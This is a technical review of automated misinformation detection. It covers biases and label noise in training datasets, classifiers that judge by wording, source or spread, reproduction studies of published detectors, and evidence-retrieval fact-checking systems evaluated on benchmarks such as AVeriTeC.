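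Fact-checkers' choice of claims introduces a different bias. They favour prominent claims that evidence can settle, so datasets built from their work contain few obscure rumours. The true statements in these datasets are also unusual, because fact-checkers rarely investigate remarks that nobody doubts. A detector trained on PolitiFact's ratings is therefore trained on disputed statements that turned out to be right, and on almost none of the routine true statements that fill a real feed.

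Training sets mostly leave out opinion and speculation because nobody can verify them, yet they make up much of what people read. Verhoeven and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a language model, rate a sample of articles from misinfo-general on a five-point scale from entirely objective to entirely subjective. It rated about 73% as mixed or more subjective, though this estimate depends on one model's ratings. Reliable outlets also published plenty of opinion. A detector in use still has to score such articles, although its training may have included few of them.

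Researchers also tend to collect examples after the event, and they may collect the false and true items from different periods. A classifier can then use the date to predict the label. When Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier only on the time of publication, it predicted the labels far better than chance in ISOT and in two collections of rumours, Twitter15 and Twitter16. Most datasets do not include dates, which makes this problem hard to detect.

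Late labelling can also give an outlet the wrong rating. Verhoeven and colleagues applied publisher ratings as they stood in October 2024 to articles from 2017 to 2022. They found that at least two sites, Viral News Network and Infinite Unknown, had changed owners during those years, so one rating covers what were in effect different publishers.

### How much noise publisher-level labels add

Publisher-level labels can be wrong for individual articles even when the outlets are rated fairly. For example, a reliable newspaper's false report that a minister has resigned would enter the training set as true, while a correct report of an election result from a website known for miracle cures would enter as misinformation.

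The share of wrong labels depends on three quantities: the share of articles that come from unreliable outlets (p), the share of those articles that are misinformation (a), and the share of reliable outlets' articles that are misinformation (b). It is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

A small check by Verhoeven and colleagues gives rough estimates of a and b. They read 157 articles from misinfo-general, chosen to cover different kinds of publisher and political leaning, and judged 30 of them non-credible. Of those 30, 26 came from outlets in the "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience" categories. If about half of the 157 came from unreliable outlets, a is about one third and b about 5%. Around 40% of the articles in misinfo-general are labelled unreliable, so p is about 0.4. For 1,000 articles, these assumptions give the following counts.

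| | Misinformation | Not misinformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unreliable outlets (label: misinformation) | 133 | 267 | 400 |
| From reliable outlets (label: true) | 30 | 570 | 600 |

Of the 1,000 articles, 297 (about 30%) are labelled wrongly. Nine-tenths of these errors are sound articles from unreliable outlets, and two-thirds of the articles labelled as misinformation are not misinformation. A perfect detector would match only 703 of the labels, whereas a program that only recognised the outlets would match all of them. Training and testing on such labels can therefore reward recognising outlets instead of detecting misinformation.

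The estimate depends most on *a*, the share of articles from unreliable outlets that are misinformation. The noise would fall to about 16% if *a* were two-thirds and rise to 39% if it were a tenth. The true noise may be lower than estimated, because the reviewers asked whether each article on its own broke journalistic norms, and a well-written false article can pass that test.

Labels based on an outlet's reliability appear to be noisier for medical news. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) links articles to fact-checked claims, using software that predicts whether an article supports or contradicts each claim. Among links for unreliable sources, 22% counted as false and 17% as true. For reliable sources, 17% counted as false and 20% as true. Nearly all the rest were undecided. These figures would make reliable sources wrong in almost half of the decided links, which is hard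 to believe. The software probably misread some articles that debunked a claim as supporting it, and claims that attract fact-checkers are not typical of medical news. Still, an outlet's rating was clearly a poor guide to individual verdicts in this collection.

Researchers accept noisy publisher-level labels because the alternative is much less data. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) describes about 1.2 million articles published by 260 sources over a year. The dataset includes ratings from seven assessment sites, which its compilers also merged into a single label per source. Merging reduces the effect of one rater's quirks on an outlet's rating, but it can't correct the label on an individual story. Verhoeven and colleagues, who removed duplicates and hid outlets' references to themselves, use their data mainly to compare a detector's performance under different conditions. They assume that a change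 which hurts a detector on publisher-level labels would also hurt it on accurate ones. This assumption is weaker than treating the labels as correct, but nobody can test it without a large set of accurate labels.

### What datasets from 2025 and 2026 do differently

Some recent datasets come from crowds instead of professional fact-checkers. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is built from notes that users added to posts on X in 2025 and that were rated Helpful. GPT-5.5, a language model, turned each post and its note into standalone claims, which were labelled false if the note refuted them and true if the note supported or clarified them. The dataset has 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages, 9,970 of them labelled true. Singh and colleagues held back the most recent claims in each language and topic for testing. Anyone can rerun the process on newer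 notes, so the dataset need not become outdated as LIAR has.

Singh and colleagues independently judged a sample of the claims and agreed with 90.3% of the labels, so the labels can reliably measure accuracy only up to about 90%. Some disagreements arose because GPT-5.5 had made a claim more specific than the original post, and others because the claim depended on a contested matter such as the status of Kashmir. Selection bias also remains, in a different form, because claims enter only through Helpful notes and the researchers removed notes about images and video. Some true claims may restate a note's correction and so could differ in style from the false ones.

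Other teams have built small sets with expert labels. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), four medical professionals labelled 950 WhatsApp messages about vaccines, after refining the instructions in trial rounds. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.65, well above the 0.38 of Allen's three fact-checkers, though on a narrower subject. About 30% of the messages were misinformation, so the set is not artificially balanced. *DariMis* (2026), a collection of YouTube videos in Dari, a language of Afghanistan, has separate labels for misinformation and for how much harm a video could do. For *MisSpans* (2026), two language specialists marked the false passages in news stories and explained each one, so that a whole story is not judged by one sentence. The work is slow, and the main set has only 250 stories.

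Language models now also help to choose what experts label. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes using one, Qwen, to pre-sort Reddit posts about cancer, because misinformation is rare enough there that a random sample would be mostly sound posts. Two cancer-care experts then labelled 200 posts that Qwen had consistently marked as misinformation and 200 that it had consistently cleared, and a third settled their disagreements. This saves the experts time but leaves out the posts that Qwen classified inconsistently, which may well be the hardest ones.

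The older datasets remain in use. About half of the claim-level papers that Xiao and Mayer surveyed relied on LIAR or other PolitiFact data. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (March 2026) reported experiments on ISOT, which contains Reuters articles from a decade earlier.

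## Classifiers that judge by wording, source and spread

Many detectors judge a post by its wording, the account or website behind it, or the way people share it. They compare these features with labelled examples and don't look anything up. Xiao and Mayer call such features proxies, because they often accompany falsehood but don't settle whether a claim is true. All the article-level detectors in their survey relied on proxies.

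### From words to a score

A text classifier first converts the text into numbers. The simplest method counts how often each word appears and ignores word order. A common refinement, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a measure of the word's rarity, usually the logarithm of the total number of articles divided by the number that contain the word. With the natural logarithm, a word that appears in ten of 10,000 articles gets a multiplier of 6.9. A word that appears in all of them gets 0, so words like "the" drop out.

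The classifier then needs a weight for each word. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, adds the weights of the words in a text and a constant, then converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights below are invented. A positive weight points towards misinformation.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| shocking | +1.6 |
| truth | +0.7 |
| vaccine | +0.2 |
| officials | −0.9 |
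| said | −1.1 |
| any other word or number | 0 |
| constant | −0.1 |

"The shocking truth about the vaccine" adds up to 2.4, which gives a score of 0.92. "Officials said the vaccine killed 4 people" adds up to −1.9, which gives 0.13. Changing 4 to 4,000 makes the claim very different but leaves the score at 0.13.

The program fits the weights to labelled examples. In the simplest version, every weight starts at zero, so every headline scores 0.5. A headline labelled as misinformation should score 1, so the program raises the weight of each word in it by a small fraction of the 0.5 error, perhaps 0.05. A true headline lowers the weights of its words in the same way. After many passes through the examples, words that are equally common in both classes have weights near zero, and words that occur mostly in one class have weights far from it. In ISOT, where nearly all the true articles open with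 "Reuters", that word would get one of the strongest weights. Because the program uses only the texts and their labels, a word that reflects how the articles were collected can get as strong a weight as one that indicates falsehood.

Word counts represent "vaccine" and "jab" as unrelated words. Embeddings instead give each word a list of numbers, often several hundred, which a separate program learns by predicting words from their neighbours in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so a classifier trained on texts that use "vaccine" but never "jab" can still handle "jab". Early embeddings gave each word one fixed list, but language models such as BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words, compute a list that depends on the rest of the sentence. To turn BERT into a detector, researchers take its list for the whole text, add one layer that converts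 the list into a score, and adjust all the model's parameters until the scores fit the labels.

Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, trained nine such models on standard datasets. Most matched or beat purpose-built detectors, some of which also used reply threads or information about users. Even BERT-Tiny, with only 4 million parameters, sometimes approached or beat the best published results.

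The same paper suggests that simple models did so well partly because the date predicts the label in some collections, including Twitter16, a set of 818 tweets. A classifier given only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which carry information about the date, did as well on Twitter16 as the best detectors.

### Who posted it

Source-based detectors use information about whoever published the item, either with its wording or alone. For an account, the features may be its age, profile text, picture and record of posts and comments. For a website, they include its address, age, hosting company, visitors and advertising. Training gives each feature a weight, as it does for words.

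An outlet's record is useful evidence about its articles. Rough estimates from Verhoeven and colleagues' sample suggest that learning an article comes from an unreliable outlet raises the chance that it is misinformation from 16% to 33%. That is enough to justify checking the article more closely, but not to label it misinformation. New accounts and websites have no record to judge by.

Every troll or bot detector that Xiao and Mayer reviewed was trained on published lists of known accounts, which investigators had compiled by hand, often from unpublished information. The detectors were over 80% accurate at finding accounts like those on the lists, but in a tenth of the papers the researchers acknowledged that their detectors could not find new kinds of behaviour.

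Xiao and Mayer describe a study of websites by Hounsel and colleagues in which all the real news sites in the training data were still online but only 34% of the misinformation sites were. A program could score well on this data by checking whether a site was offline. Hounsel and colleagues were among the few who tested their detector live, and its performance dropped sharply. One likely cause is that most websites carry no news, but the training data did not reflect this.

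### How it travels

Spread-based detectors examine the path a post takes through a platform. Researchers represent the reposts and replies as a tree, with the original post at the root and each repost linked to the post it came from. Older detectors summarise the tree with a few numbers, such as its depth, its width and the time between reposts. Newer ones use a graph neural network. Each point in the tree starts with a list of numbers describing one account or reply. The network repeatedly blends each point's list with those of its neighbours, then merges them all into one list for the whole tree, which a final layer turns into a score. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany describe one design that uses only the social network and its users, not the text.

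Detectors that judge a post by how it spreads have an advantage, since nobody can change how other people share a post just by rewording it. Xiao and Mayer agree that these detectors depend less on incidental wording than text classifiers do.

But spread-based detectors can't judge a post when it is published, because every post's tree, true or false, starts as a single point. Suppose a detector needs 200 reposts to reach a useful accuracy. If a rumour ends up with 1,000, a fifth of them will have gone out before the platform can act, and a rumour that stops at 50 will never be judged. Requiring fewer reposts would make the verdict earlier but less accurate. A verdict after 200 reposts may still come sooner than a fact-check, which Wack and colleagues found had a median delay of four days, but it can't prevent the first wave of reposts.

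Virality is also a weak sign of falsehood, because true breaking news spreads quickly too. Correctly detecting that many accounts are acting together doesn't show that they are dishonest, since a fan club or charity campaign may look the same. According to Xiao and Mayer, 55% of the network-level papers made strong assumptions about users, such as that every reader is equally likely to "catch" a rumour.

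These methods are now hard for outsiders to check, partly because Twitter ended free access to its data. Xiao and Mayer looked for the code and data behind 50 papers and found complete methods or data for 14. They then contacted 27 authors, six of whom supplied code or partial data.

### What the survey of 248 papers found

Xiao and Mayer began with 23 highly cited surveys, searched Google Scholar for the most cited papers on each type of target, and added 29 papers from security conferences. The sample covers 2009 to 2024 and only English-language text. They recorded the targets and tests of all 248 papers and studied the methods of 87 in detail. Because they left most detectors based on large language models for later work, their conclusions apply mainly to the classifiers described so far.

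Most of the tests in these papers were easy. Of the article-level papers, 42% trained a classifier on one or more chosen topics, such as the 2016 US election, and tested it on other texts about the same topics. Many papers also compared a new detector with older ones without testing any of them on new data. Fewer than 10% of all the papers tested on data from their own time, and fewer than 5% tested in real time. Only one article-level paper tested a detector against writers trying to evade it, and the detector's accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

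Xiao and Mayer then reran one detector each for articles, accounts and websites. For each type, they chose the most cited paper whose code and data they could get, so these detectors are influential but not necessarily the best.

### The news classifier that ignored the facts

The article detector that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021 combines a neural network that picks out short word patterns with one that processes the text in order. Xiao and Mayer first reran it on ISOT and on FA-KES, a collection of 804 articles about the Syrian war. Then, in May 2023, they took 100 recent articles each from Reuters and The New York Times and altered the facts in half of them, changing names and statistics and negating verbs but keeping the style.

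| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.995 |
| ISOT, "scrubbed" | 0.987 |
| FA-KES | 0.521 |
| Reuters, 100 true articles | 0.727 |
| Reuters, half with altered facts | 0.507 |
| New York Times, 100 true articles | 0.673 |
| New York Times, half with altered facts | 0.492 |

The scrubbing presumably removed obvious source markers such as the Reuters tag, but it hardly lowered the ISOT score, so the text still contained other clues to the label. On FA-KES, the detector did no better than random guessing. About 53% of those articles are true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored higher.

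The results on altered articles are close to what a detector with no sensitivity to facts would get. Suppose it calls a share t of the original articles true, and its verdicts stay the same when the facts change. It is then right about a share t of the untouched half and a share 1 − t of the altered half, so its accuracy is

t/2 + (1 − t)/2 = 1/2,

whatever t is. The measured figures were 0.507 and 0.492. With only 100 articles, chance could move them by several points, but Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, confirm that changing the facts alone did not change the classifications.

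The paper's false positive and false negative rates for these tests don't fit its accuracies. Xiao and Mayer write that the detector labelled all the true Reuters articles in the half-altered set as false. But those are 50 of the 100 original Reuters articles, unchanged, and the detector got only about 27 of the original 100 wrong, so it can have mislabelled at most about 27 of the 50. The table also lists a false positive rate of 0.71 for the original Reuters set, although that set has only true articles and the detector misjudged 27% of them.

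The error rates are therefore unusable as printed, which weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Xiao and Mayer argue that house style strongly affected the detector, since all its true training articles came from Reuters, but their evidence is mainly the error rates. The detector was not significantly more accurate on Reuters articles than on those from The New York Times. The finding that the detector ignored the facts still stands because it relies only on the accuracies.

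### The troll and website detectors

TrollMagnifier, published by Saeed and colleagues in 2022, looks for Reddit accounts that resemble Russian trolls already identified by Reddit. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its results. It uses six counts of an account's activity, but only one consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6: how often the account comments on posts that known trolls also commented on. Most of the others did no better than chance. In effect, the detector defines a troll as an account that behaves like known trolls, so it needs a new list for each campaign and misses trolls that behave differently.

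The website detector, by Baly and colleagues (2018), rates the factual reliability and political bias of 1,066 news sites. It uses each site's articles, Wikipedia page, social media accounts, web address and traffic. Xiao and Mayer removed groups of features in turn and found that the articles and Wikipedia pages alone did about as well as the full set in 11 of 12 tests. For political bias, the text features alone did better in five of six tests. The detector was therefore mostly a text classifier, although it appeared to assess the source. Xiao and Mayer couldn't test it on current websites because the code for extracting the features was missing.

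### The case for judging by style

Style-based detection still has reasonable arguments in its favour. A text classifier takes a fraction of a second, costs almost nothing to run and needs no evidence, so it can score a rumour before anyone has investigated it. False and true news also differ measurably in style. Reali (2025), in *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*, found that fake news in Spanish used simpler, more familiar words and more polarised emotion. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of psychological research, reports that misinformation in general tends to be more emotional, less varied in vocabulary and easier to read than factual news.

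These are differences between averages, though, and a detector has to judge single items. Suppose the emotionality of true and false articles follows two bell curves of equal width whose averages lie d standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of each, the best threshold classifies articles correctly with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally called medium, gives an accuracy of 60%. Reaching 85% would take a difference of about 2.1 standard deviations. Ten independent cues of medium size would together give about 79%. But emotional language, simple words and easy reading tend to occur together, so ten real cues provide less information than ten independent ones.

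The differences also vary with the subject. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (2024) found that the linguistic signs of deception differed between economy, entertainment, health, science and sports news. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (2025) reports the reverse of the usual pattern for readability. COVID-19 misinformation averaged about 11 on the Flesch scale, roughly the level of a scientific journal, while posts about monkeypox averaged 56 (higher scores mean easier text). Some of this gap may come from comparing separate datasets. According to the journal version of the study, the misinformation contained more words related to fear but few outward signs of emotion such as exclamation marks.

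Signs of falsehood also change over time. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) divided PolitiFact statements into five-year periods and found that sentiment had become a less reliable sign of misinformation than in the middle period. The false statements also named presidents and presidential candidates more often, so a classifier that learns such names will rely on outdated ones after the next election.

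Stylistic features are better at identifying a kind of writing than at identifying falsehood. In a 2018 experiment by Potthast and colleagues, summarised in Lai's *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), they separated extremely partisan from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78 but reached only 0.46 on fake news.

Language models can also judge news by its style. Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025), in *Too Good to Be True?*, gave four models 184 news items, half of them false, and told them to ignore what they knew and judge only by features such as coherence, sensational language and the use of sources. The models caught between 94.6% and 100% of the false items. Llama 3.1 classified 92.9% of all items correctly, a strong result for judging by style and hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of "consistently low performance". The other three called many true stories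 false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 57.6% of the true stories, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted fewer than 40%. More detailed instructions lowered Llama's accuracy to 79%.

Even Llama's score may not show that it can detect falsehood. The true stories came from reputable media such as Reuters and the BBC, and fact-checkers had already debunked the false ones. A model could therefore do well by recognising professional journalism, but it would then misjudge true stories by amateurs and false ones written in a professional style. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge is also hard to enforce.

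Lai's own experiment shows that genre can act as a proxy too. She gave four newer models true stories from the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake but 12.1% of the hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no gap, so the bias is avoidable. Wording didn't fully explain the bias, because when Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten in a hard-news style, the share GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%. In a sample of the errors, the models' explanations often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in itself.

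Style scores are therefore easier to justify as a way to choose what people should check first than as a way to decide what is false. *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* (2025) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that such models are at most recommender systems and not literal truth detectors.

### Fluent machine-written text

Language models make style a less useful sign of misinformation, because people inventing stories can now easily produce clean, measured prose, and honest writers can use the same tools. Lai summarises earlier work on both problems. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) found that rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets cut the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38%. Su and colleagues (2023) found that detectors were biased against machine-written text and wrongly flagged real news that a language model had only paraphrased. Recognising machine-written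 text doesn't solve the problem. Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed that it identifies where a text came from, not whether it misleads.

Machine-written falsehoods can differ in style from real news. *From Generation to Detection* compared real headlines with five sets of about 22,000 fake ones written by language models, and found the fake ones more toxic, negative and subjective. But the fake headlines came from the researchers' own prompts, and a different prompt could ask for a calmer tone.

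*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how heavily detectors rely on such cues, using 16 datasets. A language model restyled the texts so that a cue such as tone went with one label in training and the opposite label in testing. A detector that relied only on the cue would therefore score 0%. Classifiers built on BERT and a similar model, DeBERTa, fell from about 80% accuracy to below 20%, so they mostly followed the cue. Because the experiment made the cue unusually reliable in training, it shows how readily these classifiers adopt a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often real data contain one.

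Two small language models that judged the texts without training on the labels hardly changed in accuracy, but they were right only slightly more than half the time to begin with. Wan and colleagues also found that adding paraphrased, summarised and emotionally neutral versions of the texts to the training data made the trained classifiers more robust on all 16 datasets.

Style can also sway language models that judge an article by its text alone. Singh and Goyal (2026) tested three small zero-shot models, which had no task-specific training, on three datasets of news articles rewritten in a new style with the same facts. Accuracy fell far, in the worst case below random guessing, and nearly all of the drop came from sensational or emotional rewriting. The models remained as confident as before, so a platform that sent only their low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would miss many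 of these errors.

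## Systems that retrieve evidence before giving a verdict

The news classifier that Xiao and Mayer reran had nothing to compare an article with, so it gave the same verdicts after they altered the facts. Other systems judge a claim against evidence they find in documents. The full process has four steps: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, comparing it with the claim, and giving a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

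### From invented claims to real ones

This design became standard with FEVER, a dataset and contest that Thorne and colleagues launched in 2018, with Wikipedia as the only source of evidence. People wrote the claims for the dataset and made the false ones by altering true sentences. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish, so a system can refute the claim by finding the network's Wikipedia article. Evidence against FEVER's false claims nearly always exists, because each began as a true sentence.

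*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 real claims, checked by 50 fact-checking organisations, instead of invented ones. Annotators rebuilt each fact-check as a short series of questions and answers, and linked the answers to web pages published before the claim. A different annotator then saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a verdict. If this differed from the first annotator's verdict, new annotators repeated both steps, and the team dropped claims on which the verdicts still differed. AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for true statements that mislead by leaving something out.

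When a second group re-annotated 100 of AVeriTeC's claims, agreement was 0.50 (Fleiss' kappa). That is higher than the 0.38 among Allen's three fact-checkers, but both AVeriTeC groups had a published fact-check to follow. AVeriTeC leaves out claims that depend on images, but a newer contest covers them (*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

### One claim through the four steps

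In November 2020, Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman from Virginia, claimed that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the evidence for this claim from the AVeriTeC dataset. US emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Annotators labelled the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A system checking it could make a mistake at any step, from retrieving the evidence to giving the verdict.

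**Finding the claim.** A check-worthiness detector is a classifier trained on sentences that people have marked as worth checking or not. Griffith's sentence has no figure and no definite period, so a detector could easily miss it as an ordinary political boast. *Is checkworthiness generalizable?* (Nenno, 2024) trained such models on one dataset and tested them on others. Their performance dropped drastically, often below random guessing, and Nenno attributes this to the vagueness of the concept. AVeriTeC skips this step because all its claims come from fact-checks, so its scores do not measure how many claims a system would miss in a real feed.

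**Retrieving evidence.** Word-overlap search ranks documents by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The usual method, BM25, refines TF-IDF in two ways: each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents lose points. With the settings that Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe, a claim word that occurs f times in a document adds its rarity weight multiplied by

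2.5f / (f + 0.375 + 1.125L),

where L is the document's length divided by the average length. One occurrence in a document of average length gives a multiplier of 1, and five occurrences give only 1.9. One occurrence in a document four times as long gives 0.43.

Word-overlap search fails when the claim and the document use different words. This is common in SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims that experts wrote about biomedical research. For example, a claim may use "inhibits" for a drug's effect on tumour growth where the relevant abstract uses "suppresses". Search by meaning turns the claim and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and returns the passages nearest to the claim. On SciFact, one such system found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, compared with 22% for TF-IDF. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF did better,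 with 13% compared with 7% for search by meaning. News claims and web pages tend to share names and terms, which favours word matching.

Both methods would probably return pages about falling emissions for Griffith's claim, since nothing in its wording suggests a rise in 2018. To find the rise, the system first has to generate a question about whether the fall continued. Akhtar and colleagues report that better questions improved retrieval for 20 AVeriTeC claims. A Google search for the claim alone found complete evidence for six claims, adding questions generated by a language model raised this to nine, and using the annotators' own questions raised it to 16.

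**Comparing evidence and claim.** The first AVeriTeC system, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues built as a baseline, labelled each question and answer as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, then applied a fixed rule. If it found both supporting and refuting answers, the verdict was "conflicting". If the relevant answers all supported the claim or all refuted it, the verdict was "supported" or "refuted" accordingly. The 12% fall can be seen only by comparing the figures for 2007 and 2017, so a model that judges one answer at a time could label both irrelevant. The system would then base its verdict on the 2018 rise alone and output "refuted".

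Newer systems usually give a language model all the evidence at once, so it can combine figures, but numerical claims remain difficult. Across the seven systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, the average score was 16% on numerical claims and 30% on claims about events or properties.

**Choosing the verdict.** The annotators evidently thought the claim was misleading because it left out the rise. That is a judgement about emphasis rather than arithmetic, and a system with all three answers could easily choose "supported" instead. Even if emissions of all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would have been about 6,690 million tonnes, still 9% below 2007.

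In the 2025 contest, no system scored above 10% on claims labelled "conflicting" or "not enough evidence", and some systems never output those labels. Teams had little reason to work on them, because the two labels covered only 5.9% of the test claims, while 71.9% were labelled "refuted".

### The 2025 contest and its limits

Most leading systems in the 2024 contest relied on commercial language models, which are costly and hard for other researchers to rerun. For 2025, Akhtar and colleagues allowed only models whose weights anyone can download. Each system had to run on a single graphics card with 23 GB of memory, average no more than a minute per claim, and make no calls to outside services. It searched a fixed store of documents, with about 1,000 web addresses for each claim, instead of the live web. A verdict counted only if it was right and a language model judge found that the system's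 evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence.

The winner, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, scored 33.2%, compared with 20.2% for the organisers' baseline. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the system's simple design. Before the test, the system cuts the stored documents into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and computes an embedding for each. For a new claim, it finds the 40 nearest chunks and keeps ten. To avoid ten copies of the same news story, it chooses them one by one, rewarding similarity to the claim and penalising similarity to chunks already chosen. Similarity to the claim counts three times as much. Each chunk comes with the text before and after it, which makes about 33 pages in total. Qwen3, a language model with 14 billion parameters, reads these in one pass. It writes up to ten questions with answers and sources,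 and rates each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5. The system outputs the verdict with the highest rating.

Ullrich and Drchal credit their win mainly to the amount of text the model received, since most rivals passed on shorter extracts.

It is hard to judge performance on the open web from the score of 33.2%. The organisers had put the annotators' own evidence in the store, along with results from searches that used the annotators' questions and answers, which made retrieval easier than it would be for a new claim. But the scoring may reject good evidence, since two people can refute a claim from different sources. The original measure compared wording and had a pass mark of 0.25, but the evidence of two annotators working on the same claim scored only 0.22 on average. The language-model judge is better but still rough. Its scores correlated at about 0.41 with human ratings of how well the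 evidence covered the reference.

Stronger systems exist outside these rules. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 winner, InFact, scored 63%, but on different claims and with the older measure, so the two years' scores are not comparable. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set, scoring only the verdict and not the evidence, as 72.4% for InFact with GPT-4o and 75.2% for HerO, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model. Always answering "refuted" would be right 61% of the time on that set. Chatbots and agents that search the live web are not bound by any of the contest's limits.

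### Nine models on four datasets

Usmanova and colleagues tested nine models, including two from the 2025 contest, on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. ClimateFEVER pairs 7,675 climate claims with Wikipedia passages. ClimateCheck has 3,199 climate claims from social media, which systems must check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. The table shows macro F1 for six of the nine models, including random guessing. Llama 70B appears twice, once with search results and once without evidence.

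| System | Evidence it receives | SciFact | AVeriTeC | ClimateFEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANCTUARY | Own search | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| AIC CTU (2025 winner) | Own search | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 70B | BM25 results | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 70B | None | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Longformer, trained on each dataset | None | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
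| TF-IDF classifier, trained on each dataset | None | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Random guessing | None | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

SANCTUARY had the best macro F1 on SciFact, 0.70, but scored only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which is no better than guessing. A TF-IDF classifier that saw only the claim scored 0.59 there. SANCTUARY came third in the contest (Usmanova and colleagues call it the runner-up), but it beat the contest winner on all four datasets. The two rankings can differ because the contest counts a verdict only when the evidence is adequate, while macro F1 ignores the evidence.

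Retrieval accounts for much of these systems' weakness. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the results of a word-overlap search with the passages that annotators had linked to each claim, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The largest gains were on ClimateFEVER, where a claim typically needs two to five passages from different articles. ClimateCheck is hard to search because its posts and abstracts share few words. For a post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", one system retrieved an unrelated abstract on sea-surface temperature.

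Bad evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Llama, 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions with the same prompt. It got 51 right from the claim alone, 24 with evidence from a TF-IDF search, and 55 with the correct evidence. A likely reason for the drop is that the prompts ask for "not enough information" when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. After a failed search, that answer is reasonable but counts as wrong. On a platform, it would do less harm than calling a true claim false, but both errors lower accuracy equally. Allowing a second search when the model was unsure raised the result from 24 to 30.

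Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but their ClimateCheck results only partly support this. Llama 70B was right on 34.5% of those claims with retrieved evidence, so a gain of 15 points would bring it to about 50%, still below the 53.9% it reached with no evidence. (The sum is approximate because the two tests used slightly different searches.) Claude Opus 4.8 got 39 of 55 ClimateCheck claims right with the correct abstracts and 38 with none. Some of the labels may also be unreliable. Two language models reviewed 40 errors sampled from the four datasets, and both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label rather than a mistake by the system.

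### How a claim alone can be enough

A model that never sees evidence can still beat guessing in several ways. The simplest is to favour the most common label. Always answering "refuted" would be right on 62% of AVeriTeC's original test claims. Macro F1 largely removes this advantage, and the same strategy would score only 0.19 on it.

Trained classifiers can also learn which subjects and phrases go with which label, as style-based detectors do. The TF-IDF classifier beat guessing by 0.27 in macro F1 on ClimateCheck but only by 0.06 on SciFact, so the subject and wording of a claim seem to predict its label far better when the claim comes from social media than when an expert wrote it. A classifier like this would fail on a new kind of rumour, and it cannot give a reason that a reader could check.

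Language models may also have learned in training whether a claim turned out to be true. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with people's names, place names and dates replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, the model was completely confident that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, but rejected the claim once the names were replaced.

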